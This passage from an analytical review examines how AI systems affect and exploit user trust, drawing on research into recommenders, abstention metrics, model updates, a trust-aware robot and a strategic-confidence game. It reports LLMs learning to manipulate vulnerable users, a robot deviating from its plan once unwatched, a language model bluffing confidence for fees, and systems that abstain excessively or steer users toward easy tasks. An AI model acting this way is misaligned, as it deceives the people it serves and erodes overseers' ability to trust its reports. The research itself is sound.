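Later theory confirms that the incentive is general. *Performative Power* (2022) distinguishes learning, in which a firm fits its model to people as they are, from steering, in which it moves them towards data it prefers. If a firm measures prediction error after its model has affected people, a model chosen to minimise that error does at least as well as one fitted to their earlier behaviour, and it may do better by making people more predictable. This is true by definition, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how strong it is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) connects its strength to a platform's power over its participants.

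Which of two recommenders looks better can depend on whether they are scored by users' initial or final preferences. In a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), one recommender scored 7.49 by users' final preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. With a penalty for changing preferences, the scores were 5.28 by final preferences and 6.21 by initial ones. A designer who measured only users' final satisfaction would have chosen the recommender without the penalty, which had changed what users preferred.

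Experiments on whether feeds change people's political views have produced mixed results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the study involved nearly 5,000 users and that the effects persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. It adds that earlier experiments with Meta had found little effect from switching the algorithm off. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations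 had no detectable polarising effect, though the exposure was short.

Users also influence the algorithm. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign of sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted and that the recommender learned from the new data. This supports the feedback loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, but neither this study nor the experiments on X and YouTube tested whether rewarding accurate prediction makes users more predictable.

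Studies of language models provide evidence on separate parts of the process. Suggestions can change what people work on. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote about social media with an AI assistant covered a narrower and systematically different set of topics than people who wrote alone. Those assistants favoured one side of the debate, not the topics that were easiest for them. Training can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Like this manipulation, steering aimed at a few users would be hard to see in an average over all users.

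The closest evidence from real chatbot use comes from Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They analysed a year of conversations from about 167,000 users of a site that gave access to ChatGPT, and measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three model version switches they could test. Over the whole year, though, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. An analysis that followed individual heavy users suggested a decline after version switches, but on the main measure it fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and can't yet say why the drops occurred, and less varied messages aren't necessarily easier for the system to handle.

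No published study appears to show that a deployed assistant steered users towards easy tasks because a calibration score rewarded it. Testing this would require randomly assigning users to assistants trained with or without such a score, then recording which requests the users stopped making. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are well placed to run randomised trials of this kind, since they control the chatbots and have long records of their use.

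### Answering only when confident

The simplest way for a system to choose its tasks is to decline some of them. Researchers call this selective prediction, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between errors and refusals. The model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk as its average loss on those questions. Selective risk is the error rate if each wrong answer counts as 1.

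A stricter threshold never increases coverage, and it usually reduces selective risk if confidence is informative. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes how to draw the risk-coverage curve by moving the threshold from 0 to 1 and plotting risk against coverage at each setting. A smaller area under the curve means better performance across all levels of coverage.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports results for the model Qwen-7B on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With a confidence score based on the likelihood of each answer, accuracy on answered questions was 62.5% when the model answered 80% of the questions and 74.3% when it answered 50%. But out of every 100 questions asked, the number answered correctly fell from 50 to 37, while wrong answers fell from 30 to 13. The model would have been right on about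 43% of the 30 extra questions it declined, so declining them produces more right answers only if someone else can answer them more accurately.

A better confidence score can reduce errors without reducing coverage. In the same study, Qwen-7B verified its own answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 27.1% with this self-verification score and 36.9% with a score based on average likelihood. Self-verification improved resolution because it was better at selecting which questions to answer. Applying a stricter threshold to the same score does not improve resolution.

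Common measures score abstentions differently. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, whereas the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. Accuracy on answered questions ignores both abstentions and the resulting loss of coverage. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) shows how this can make a system look better than it is. In a document search test, one system never invented an answer to any of the five questions that the document couldn't answer, but it also declined eight that the document could answer, which made it "simply a reticent system".

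### Triage and steering

Whether declining a task helps depends on what happens to the task next. In *Talk to Right Specialists* (2025), a system that can't handle a query can either tell the user that it has no answer or pass the query to a human expert, perhaps with the evidence it has already collected. The refusal is a form of triage if the user or an expert then does the task, but the system has steered the user if they abandon the task or switch to an easier one.

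In the running example, suppose the user's trust is 0.9 on every task she gives the system. The table compares four ways of handling the 50 hard tasks.

| | System does them | User does them alone (triage) | Nobody does them | Easy tasks replace them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the system handles | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Its success rate on those tasks | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Gap between trust and reliability | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
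| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Original tasks that end right, of 100 | 70 | 77.5 | 45 | 45 |

Triage and steering produce the same gap and the same Brier score, because both measures count only the tasks the system handled, and trust is exact on all of those. Replacing hard tasks with easy ones looks best in a usage log, which would show 90 successes in 100 requests, even though only 45 of the user's original tasks are done correctly. Counting outcomes over a task list fixed in advance would reveal the difference.

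A score that takes coverage into account goes part of the way. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this one, which is the abstention score of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale, with a threshold τ:

utility = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − τ)

With τ at 0.65, the user's own success rate, the score equals her gain per task over working alone. That gain is 0.05 if the system answers everything and 0.125 if it answers only the easy tasks. But this assumes that she does every declined task herself. If nobody does those tasks, a refusal has no value and τ should be zero. Answering everything then scores 0.70, while answering only the easy tasks scores 0.45. The right threshold therefore depends on what users do after a refusal, which may not appear in the system's own record.

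Triage works well when the user has information the system lacks. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that fills in forms from a student's documents. In automated tests, it flagged about 15–20% of questions as unanswerable, and it asks the student for the missing information. For example, a student can easily say whether they have ever been convicted of a felony, even if no document contains the answer.

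The same refusal is less useful to someone who asked for help because she couldn't do the task. If she has no chance of doing the hard tasks alone, triage has the same result as dropping those tasks.

Dropping hard tasks can still be sensible when errors are harmful. If, as assumed earlier, the only penalty is L points for each wrong answer accepted from the system, dropping the hard tasks earns 45 − 5L points. This beats relying on the system for everything when L exceeds 1, but triage earns 32.5 points more than dropping the hard tasks for any L.

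Some assistants already offer substitutes for requests they can't handle. In *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning*, Spaeh, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a method for assistants that answer questions about business data. When the assistant can't answer a question, the method suggests a similar one that it should be able to answer. They tested the method on questions from real user logs, many of them put to related assistants with different abilities. One version of the assistant could answer only 391 of 2,029 questions, or 19%. If users always accepted an answerable substitute, the recorded success rate could rise towards 100% without the assistant gaining any new ability.

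Spaeh and colleagues were trying to help users who were stuck, not to improve a calibration score, and users can reject a suggestion. They also scored each suggestion on its similarity to the original question, which limits how much the two can differ. Even so, they report that examples of past successes and failures led the model to suggest "more conservative questions". In one example, a user wants to know how many days late payments were on average, which this version of the assistant can't calculate. It suggests asking how many invoices were paid late. The two questions use similar words, but the number of late invoices doesn't show how late the payments were.

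## Changing performance to fit what users already believe

A designer can change a system's performance to fit a user's mistaken belief about it, instead of correcting the belief. This differs from the case of the table-clearing robot, which dropped bottles to lower a person's trust, because here the user's trust stays the same, at least at first.

In the running example, suppose the user's trust is 0.7 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones. She underrates the system on the easy tasks, where it is right 90% of the time, but 0.7 is still above her threshold of 0.65, so she relies on it for those. She does the hard tasks herself and gets 77.5 right overall.

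| | No change | User learns how good the system is | System gets worse on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust on easy and hard tasks | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5 |
| Success rate on easy and hard tasks | 90%, 50% | 90%, 50% | 70%, 50% |
| Mean squared gap within each kind of task | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Tasks that end right | 77.5 | 77.5 | 67.5 |

The original gap was harmless because she was already making the best choice on both kinds of task. Correcting her belief gains no right answers and making the system worse loses ten, yet both remedies reduce the squared gap by the same amount. The Brier score differs between them because its second term, R(1 − R), grows when the system's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%.

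The loss is harder to see when trust is lower. If her trust on easy tasks were 0.6, she would do all 100 tasks herself and get 65 right. Cutting the system's success rate on easy tasks to 60% would then match her trust without changing that total, so she would have no reason to complain. But accurate trust in the original system would have raised her total to 77.5, and after the cut she could no longer gain anything by learning to trust the system.

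### Expected plans and explanations

People who supervise a robot may stop it when it does something unexpected, even if it is doing the right thing. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner for this situation, which gives the robot an accurate description of its task and a second description of what its supervisor believes about the task. In one example, a rover on Mars can carry soil, rock and metal samples together, but the astronaut supervising it thinks it must empty its store before collecting another sample. If the rover goes straight to the next sample, the astronaut will think it has made a mistake.

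Researchers call a plan explicable if it is the one the supervisor expects. The rover can carry out the expected plan and empty its store each time, which takes extra steps and doesn't change the astronaut's belief. Or it can keep its own shorter plan and explain it, for instance by telling the astronaut that the store holds several samples. An explanation here is a set of facts that updates the supervisor's description of the task, and a minimally complete explanation is the smallest set that makes the robot's plan look best to her. Messages take effort too, so the planner adds that effort to the effort of the steps.

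The planner works out when an expected plan is worth its extra cost. It divides trust into four levels and assumes that a supervisor at each level watches the robot with a fixed probability ω, which falls as trust rises. After an expected plan, trust rises by one level. After an unexpected plan, trust also rises if she wasn't watching, because all she knows is that the robot reached its goal. If she was watching, trust may stay level or fall, depending on how far the plan was from what she expected. In their tests, Zahedi and colleagues assumed that it always fell. The expected cost of a plan is

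(1 − ω) × cost of the full plan + ω × cost when she is watching

A supervisor who watches an unexpected plan will stop it at some point, so the second cost includes the steps taken before then and a penalty for missing the goal. For each trust level, the planner picks the plan that minimises the total cost over a long series of tasks, with later tasks counting for less.

On a set of four rover tasks, the planner followed the plan the astronaut expected at the three lower trust levels. It followed its own best plan at the highest level, when the astronaut was least likely to be looking. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always did what the astronaut expected.

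The researchers then tested the approach on 79 people, nearly all of them students at their university. Over ten rounds, a robot crossed an office map or fetched coffee. Its map differed from the one participants saw, and in three of the four tasks its best route looked impossible on theirs. In each round, a participant could either watch the robot or earn 100 points by labelling pictures. Watching earned 100 points if the robot succeeded, lost 200 if it failed, and earned 50 if the participant stopped the robot when it seemed to go wrong. After each round, participants answered Muir's trust questionnaire, and their answers determined the next task.

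The trust-aware robot took the expected route at the two lower trust levels and its own best route at the two higher ones. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 in the trust-aware robot, 0.55 in a robot that chose between the routes at random, and 0.39 in one that always took its own best route. Trust rose somewhat faster in a robot that always took the expected route than in the trust-aware robot, but the difference was not significant. The trust-aware robot did better than that robot on a measure that combined the robot's steps with the minutes people spent watching, averaging 156 compared with 3,170 (lower is better).

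Most of this twentyfold difference comes from the fourth task, which participants reached only at the highest trust level. In that task, the robot's own route cost 19 and the expected route, which led through rubble, cost 500. If trust rose by one level per round, the robot would do this task in seven of the ten rounds. Its steps alone would then cost 161 over all ten rounds with the trust-aware policy and 3,537 with the expected routes, close to the reported averages. If the robot had repeated the third task instead, where the routes cost 8 and 17, the trust-aware policy would have reduced the total cost by only about half.

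Zahedi and colleagues also excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they judged that these people had seen too little of it. Their reported statistics imply that 52 participants remained, including only ten with the robot that always met expectations. This exclusion is awkward in a study of trust, because people who quickly come to trust a robot also stop watching it.

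The experiment compared only routes and did not test explanations. In the fourth task, any explanation with a cost below 481 would have had a lower cost than the expected route, and a participant who saw the robot's map would presumably have wanted the robot to take the short route. The planner also treats each task as independent, so it doesn't count the benefit of the supervisor remembering an explanation in later tasks.

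The robot builds trust by following the plan its supervisor expects, but once she stops watching, it does something else. Her trust that it will reach its goal is still accurate, because Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's map is correct. For cases where the map might be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't build more trust than it deserves.

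### Updates that fail in new places

A developer can also make a user's beliefs about a system wrong by improving the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), for systems that recommend an action while a person makes the decision. A workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital after discharge. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make the wrong decision for some of them.

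Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one on 85. If the new version gets 72 of those 80 right, C is 0.9, and users will see eight errors on cases the old version got right.

The researchers tested the effect of such errors with a game in which crowdworkers labelled objects as defective or not, with help from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as being wrong on every blue square. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice lost 16, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. For some players, an update after 75 of the 150 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.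 The update helped if it only removed old errors. If it introduced new kinds of error, players did worse than those who had no update, because they had to learn the pattern again.

The payoffs make this unsurprising. A player who knows the original pattern accepts the 80 right answers in every 100 and earns $3.20. In the worst case, the updated Marvin makes all 15 of its errors on objects where she has learned to trust it. She would then earn $2.60 from 65 right answers and lose $2.40 on the 15 wrong ones, for a total of $0.20. Once she learned the new pattern, she would earn $3.40, only $0.20 more than before the update.

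Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was better at ranking cases by risk in all six comparisons, but its compatibility score was only between 0.40 and 0.76. They therefore proposed a new training loss:

loss = L + λD

L is the usual penalty for errors, and D is the same penalty counted only on the examples the old version got right. An error on one of those examples therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as an error the old version also made. As the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but further gains required larger losses.

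They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one, including its mistakes. This gave a worse tradeoff than penalising new errors. Imitation fits performance to everything users have learned about the system, including where it fails, while the penalty protects only the correct answers that users may rely on.

Even that protection can be broader than a particular user needs, since new errors don't harm her on tasks where she never relied on the system. Martinez, Gal and colleagues fitted the training loss to individual users in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020). This improved the tradeoff between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

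Later research found the same problem in language models. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect on task-specific models when developers replace the general model underneath, for example Llama 1 with Llama 2. It counts negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The method trains a small add-on to the new model. Training keeps the add-on's predictions close to the new version's where the add-on already predicts the correct next word or word fragment, and pulls them towards the old version's elsewhere. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

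Echterhoff and colleagues go further than Bansal and colleagues by arguing that some consistency in mistakes is valuable. A user who has learned to cope with a familiar error may miss a different one that replaces it. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot miscounts things will recount them, but may not check the dates if those start going wrong instead. Their measure penalises a change from one wrong answer to another but not from a wrong answer to a right one, so it supports keeping mistakes only when the developer can't correct them.

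Negative flips also occur in more recent models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined six pairs of successive versions of openly available models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tried to predict such failures from the models' confidence and from how much the two versions disagreed. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates.

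Users may not know that a system has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which people often kept their trust in a system after an update made it worse. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked Mistral's chatbot for a month, during which the company moved it to a new interface. The average score the chatbot gave presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, although a user would have noticed little more than a renamed option. The drop shows how much a system's output can change with little visible sign, though it isn't a fall in reliability, because the scores are judgments with no agreed right answer.

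People seem to explore again when they know a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The way they phrased requests had become narrow by their last sessions with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 it varied about as much as a first-time user's. This is only indirect evidence about trust, since people can change how they write without changing how accurate they think a model is.

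### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Sometimes users can make a belief about a system true just by acting on it, so nobody has to alter the system. In the rover tests, Zahedi and colleagues set the probability that the supervisor watches the robot to one minus her trust. Suppose the robot always follows its own best plan and she stops it whenever she is watching. It then reaches its goal only when she isn't watching, which happens with probability equal to her trust. Her trust would be perfectly calibrated at every level, although the robot would never fail if she left it alone.

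The same thing can happen in medicine with much worse results. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has severe side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. A model trained on past records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive six months, and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only patients who don't benefit from it.

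The numbers in this example are invented. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months if all are treated and 20 if none are.

| | Everyone gets treatment | Only slow-growing tumours get treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours, of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours, of 100 | 40 | 20 |
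| All survivors, of 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Gap between the original prediction and survival, fast-growing tumours | 0 | 0.2 |
| Brier score if the model learns from the current records | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Resolution if the model learns from the current records | 0.01 | 0.04 |

AUC is the probability that the model predicted a higher chance of survival for a random survivor than for a random patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises after the change because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that checked only AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more patients were dying within six months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations with values they consider reasonable and found harmful policies that raised AUC by more than 0.1.

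A calibration check detects this change at first, because the original model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% now survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the prediction becomes 20% and the gap disappears. The Brier score and resolution are then both better than before the policy changed, and neither shows that the hospital caused the low survival rate.

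A doctor with no model could do the same. If she wrongly believed that treated patients with fast-growing tumours had a 20% chance of survival, she might withhold treatment as futile, and 20% would survive. Her belief would be miscalibrated before she acted on it but would match the survival rate afterwards.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about calibration. They assume two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. For each group,

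change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

where treatment is 1 if the group gets it and 0 if not. For fast-growing tumours this is (0 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.2. A model that was calibrated on the old records therefore stays calibrated only if, in each group, either the treatment didn't change or it has no effect. So if the hospital never retrains a model and its predictions stay accurate, using it made no difference to survival in either group. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

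Poor calibration after deployment isn't proof of harm either. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of a group will have a heart attack without treatment, doctors respond by prescribing a drug, and only 20% have one. The gap is 0.2, as in the cancer example, but here it measures how many heart attacks the doctors prevented. A hospital that withdrew the model because its predictions had become inaccurate would lose that benefit. The better test is a randomised trial that gives only some care-givers access to the model. Comparing outcomes between the two groups' patients shows whether the model helped, even if its accuracy changed.

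### When meeting expectations helps the user

Raising performance to meet a user's expectations is good for her. If her trust is 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.7 on hard ones, she relies on the system for everything and gets 70 tasks right. If the system improves from 50% to 70% on the hard tasks, its accuracy there matches her trust and she gets 80 right.

It can also be worth giving up some accuracy to keep a system succeeding where it already does. Suppose the user correctly expects the system to be right on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the developer has two possible updates, both right 80% of the time overall. The first leaves the easy tasks at 90% and raises the hard ones to 70%. The second gets 70% of the easy tasks right and 90% of the hard ones. Once the user has learned how either version performs, she will rely on it for everything and get 80% right. Until then, she gets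 77.5% right with the first update, the same as before, and only 67.5% with the second.

Each task she does with outdated beliefs thus loses ten times as much as the 1% a developer might give up to avoid that loss. If the compatible version reached only 68% on hard tasks, she would end with 79 right instead of 80 but would never fall below 77.5. With the other version, she would need to do four tasks with accurate beliefs for every one with outdated beliefs just to match her results without the update.

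Explaining the update would be better still, but it may not be possible. Bansal and colleagues point out that developers update systems often, that one update can change many answers, and that the changes may be impossible to summarise in terms people understand. Sheng and Lu's results make this harder, since a developer who can't predict where a new version will fail can't warn users about it. Sheng and Lu suggest sending questions that look risky back to the old model, which preserves some of the answers users rely on while the new version handles the other questions.

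A robot that knows exactly how its map differs from its supervisor's could explain the difference, so taking the longer route she expects is harder to justify. In the first office task, though, the detour was small, with a plan cost of 8 for the expected route and 6 for the best one. If the supervisor will see the robot only once, the detour may well take less effort than an explanation. But if they work together every day, one explanation that she remembers could replace all the later detours.

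## A delegation game in which accurate trust carries little information

A system that can tell when it is likely to fail could warn the user, but each warning loses money if the company behind the system earns a fee for every task handed over. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this conflict in a model where an AI agent knows its exact chance of success on every task, so any fault in its reports comes from its incentives, not from poor self-knowledge. A user can learn how the agent distorts its reports, correct for the distortion and end up with perfectly accurate trust, yet still not know which tasks to hand over.

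### How a round works

The game has two rounds, and each follows the same steps.

1. The agent gets a task and privately learns whether it is easy or hard. In the experiments described below, it succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.
2. It reports high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent sends whichever report will earn it more in fees over the two rounds.
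3. The user reads the report and either delegates the task or does it herself.
4. If she delegates, she pays the fee and sees whether the agent succeeds. If she doesn't, the agent earns nothing and she never finds out how it would have done.
5. She uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about whether the agent is honest and whether it is able. An able agent gets easy tasks 80% of the time, and a less able one 20%.

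A completed task is worth 1 point to the user. If she does it herself, she always succeeds but spends 0.5 points of effort, so she earns 0.5. Delegating carries a fee of 0.1 points, so she earns an average of 0.75 from an easy task and 0.05 from a hard one. She should delegate whenever her trust, T, is above 0.6. The agent collects its fee even if it fails, and only the risk of losing the next fee restrains it.

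### Why honest reports don't last

In the last round there is no next fee to lose. If the user delegates only after a high report, every strategic agent will report high, whatever the task. High reports then come from all the easy tasks and from the strategic agents' hard ones:

odds that a high report means an easy task = P(easy) / P(hard and the agent is strategic)

With the payoffs above, delegating after a high report is worthwhile only if these odds are at least 1.8. Arghal and colleagues use this condition to divide the last round into regions. The table illustrates these regions with numbers calculated from their formulas.

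| | Conditional trust | Distrust | Blind trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a task is easy | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| Chance that the agent is honest | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| What strategic agents report | Always high | Always high | The opposite of the truth |
| User's trust after a high report | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| User's trust after a low report | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| What she delegates | Tasks with a high report | Nothing | Everything |

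In the distrust example, the user doesn't delegate even the easy tasks of honest agents, because she can't distinguish them from bluffs. Under blind trust, she delegates regardless of the report, so a strategic agent gains nothing by choosing one report over the other and can reverse them. Its reversed reports exactly cancel the honest ones, so the report gives her no information. Blind trust requires a highly able agent. It can't occur when nearly all agents are honest, because a low report would then reliably indicate a hard task. Conditional trust is possible wherever blind trust is.

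One might expect the first round to be more honest, because the agent has a reputation to protect. Suppose that it is, and that the user believes every report. If a task with a high report fails, she will put it down to bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A high report also makes the agent look able. If she began with a 50% belief that it was, a high report raises this to 80% and a low one cuts it to 20%. An agent with a hard task can therefore lie, collect the fee and improve its reputation at the same time, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning a pattern from which neither side gains by departing. (The proof for the first round sets aside last-round outcomes that leave both sides worse off than another available outcome. Without that restriction honesty can survive, but only where the agent earns the same whatever it reports.)

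How much a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends mainly on how a failure would affect its reputation. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it reports high every time. If one failure would end her trust, it reports high every time only when the first round makes up more than about 46% of its total payoff. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It can't stop bluffing altogether, because the user would then attribute failures to bad luck again and bluffing would carry no risk.

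### Low reports that prevent a visible failure

The user sees the outcome only when she delegates, so an agent can avoid failing in front of her by talking her out of delegating. On a hard task, it can do this by telling the truth about its chances. But it can also fail at easy tasks, so an agent that cares a great deal about the next round might discourage her from delegating those too.

Suppose all other strategic agents always report high, and that one failure would end the user's trust. The user then takes a low report as proof that the agent is honest, so the agent is sure to earn the next fee. By reporting an easy task as hard, the agent gives up today's fee and avoids a 15% risk of losing tomorrow's. The agent gains from this if the first round makes up less than about 13% of its total payoff.

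The advantage disappears if other strategic agents also understate their confidence, because a low report would no longer prove honesty. Arghal and colleagues show that understatement can't be part of an equilibrium in which the user delegates after high reports and rejects low ones, at least where the report affects the agent's pay. It survives only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Strategic agents then give low reports on every easy task, to get hired, and high reports on some hard tasks, to avoid a visible failure. Honest agents still give high reports on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. Such equilibria exist in theory, but users seem unlikely to learn to read confidence this way.

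### Two kinds of task under one report

A user who knows the reporting rule and the mix of agents always has accurate trust. Bayes' rule gives her the success rate of the tasks that receive each report, and calibration requires her trust to match that rate. This is true whether the agent is honest, bluffs half the time or always reports high.

Suppose the user in the running example, who relies on the system when T is above 0.65, can't tell easy tasks from hard ones herself but knows how often the system sends each report.

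| | Honest reports | High on easy tasks and half of hard ones | High on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a high report | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Success rate, and her trust, after a high report | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| Success rate, and her trust, after a low report | 50% | 50% | No low reports |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.197 | 0.21 |
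| Tasks that end right | 77.5 | 73.75 | 70 |

As the system pools more hard tasks with the easy ones, the user gets fewer tasks right. Calibration error stays at zero, but resolution and the Brier score both get worse.

Teaching her about the bluffing may not help either. If the system always reported high and she had believed it, the lesson would lower her trust from 0.9 to 0.7 on every task, but she would still rely on every answer. A general warning could have the same effect.

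With more hard tasks, the same lesson helps a little. Suppose 70 of the 100 tasks are hard, so the system is right on 62% overall. A user who believed its high reports would delegate everything and get 62 right. One who knew that it always reported high would set her trust at 0.62, do everything herself and get 65. Honest reports would have given her 72.5. Scepticism can't recover that difference, because the reports don't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

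### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the agent. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success on the task (either 0.85 or 0.15), the payoffs, and the user's current beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability. It also stated that the user would update by Bayes' rule, that the model was strategic and able, and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. It instructed the model to maximise its own payoff. Before choosing a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected in each round from each option. The researchers collected only the first-round report, across 100 combinations of user beliefs and round weights, with 20 attempts at each kind of task.

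The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. It reported low confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks, too few to test the theory of understatement. In nearly all of those cases, it had stated that a low report would bring a better payoff in the next round, which fits protecting its reputation.

The figure of 56% depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The researchers report rates for five versions, and these range from 56% to 86%. Even so, the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When a strategic agent's only equilibrium strategy was to report high every time, the model reported high on about 72% of hard tasks. Its stated payoffs explain the gap, because it put the chance of delegation after a high report at 68% on average when delegation was certain, and it also expected to lose the user's trust when its reputation was safe. A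 model that predicted its user more accurately would presumably bluff more.

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once when asked plainly and once within the game, and could report any confidence from 0 to 1. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked within the game |
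|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.9 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but most of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The drop remained when they shortened the game prompt, when they allowed longer answers and when they removed the instruction to reason, so it may have little to do with strategy.

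The loss of information is clearer evidence of a problem. A user could correct for the average overconfidence by subtracting 0.19 from every report, which would make her trust accurate on average. But the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers would still be half of what it was when the model answered plainly. More than half of the reports in the game were exactly 1, and a correction based only on the reported confidence can't separate the right answers among them from the wrong ones.

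### What the user loses

To measure the loss from bluffing, Arghal and colleagues first calculate the potential gain from delegation, which is the difference between what a user earns working alone and what she would earn with an honest agent. They then calculate how much of that gain two kinds of user lose because of how the language model reports. A naive user believes every report, while a sophisticated user knows how often strategic agents bluff.

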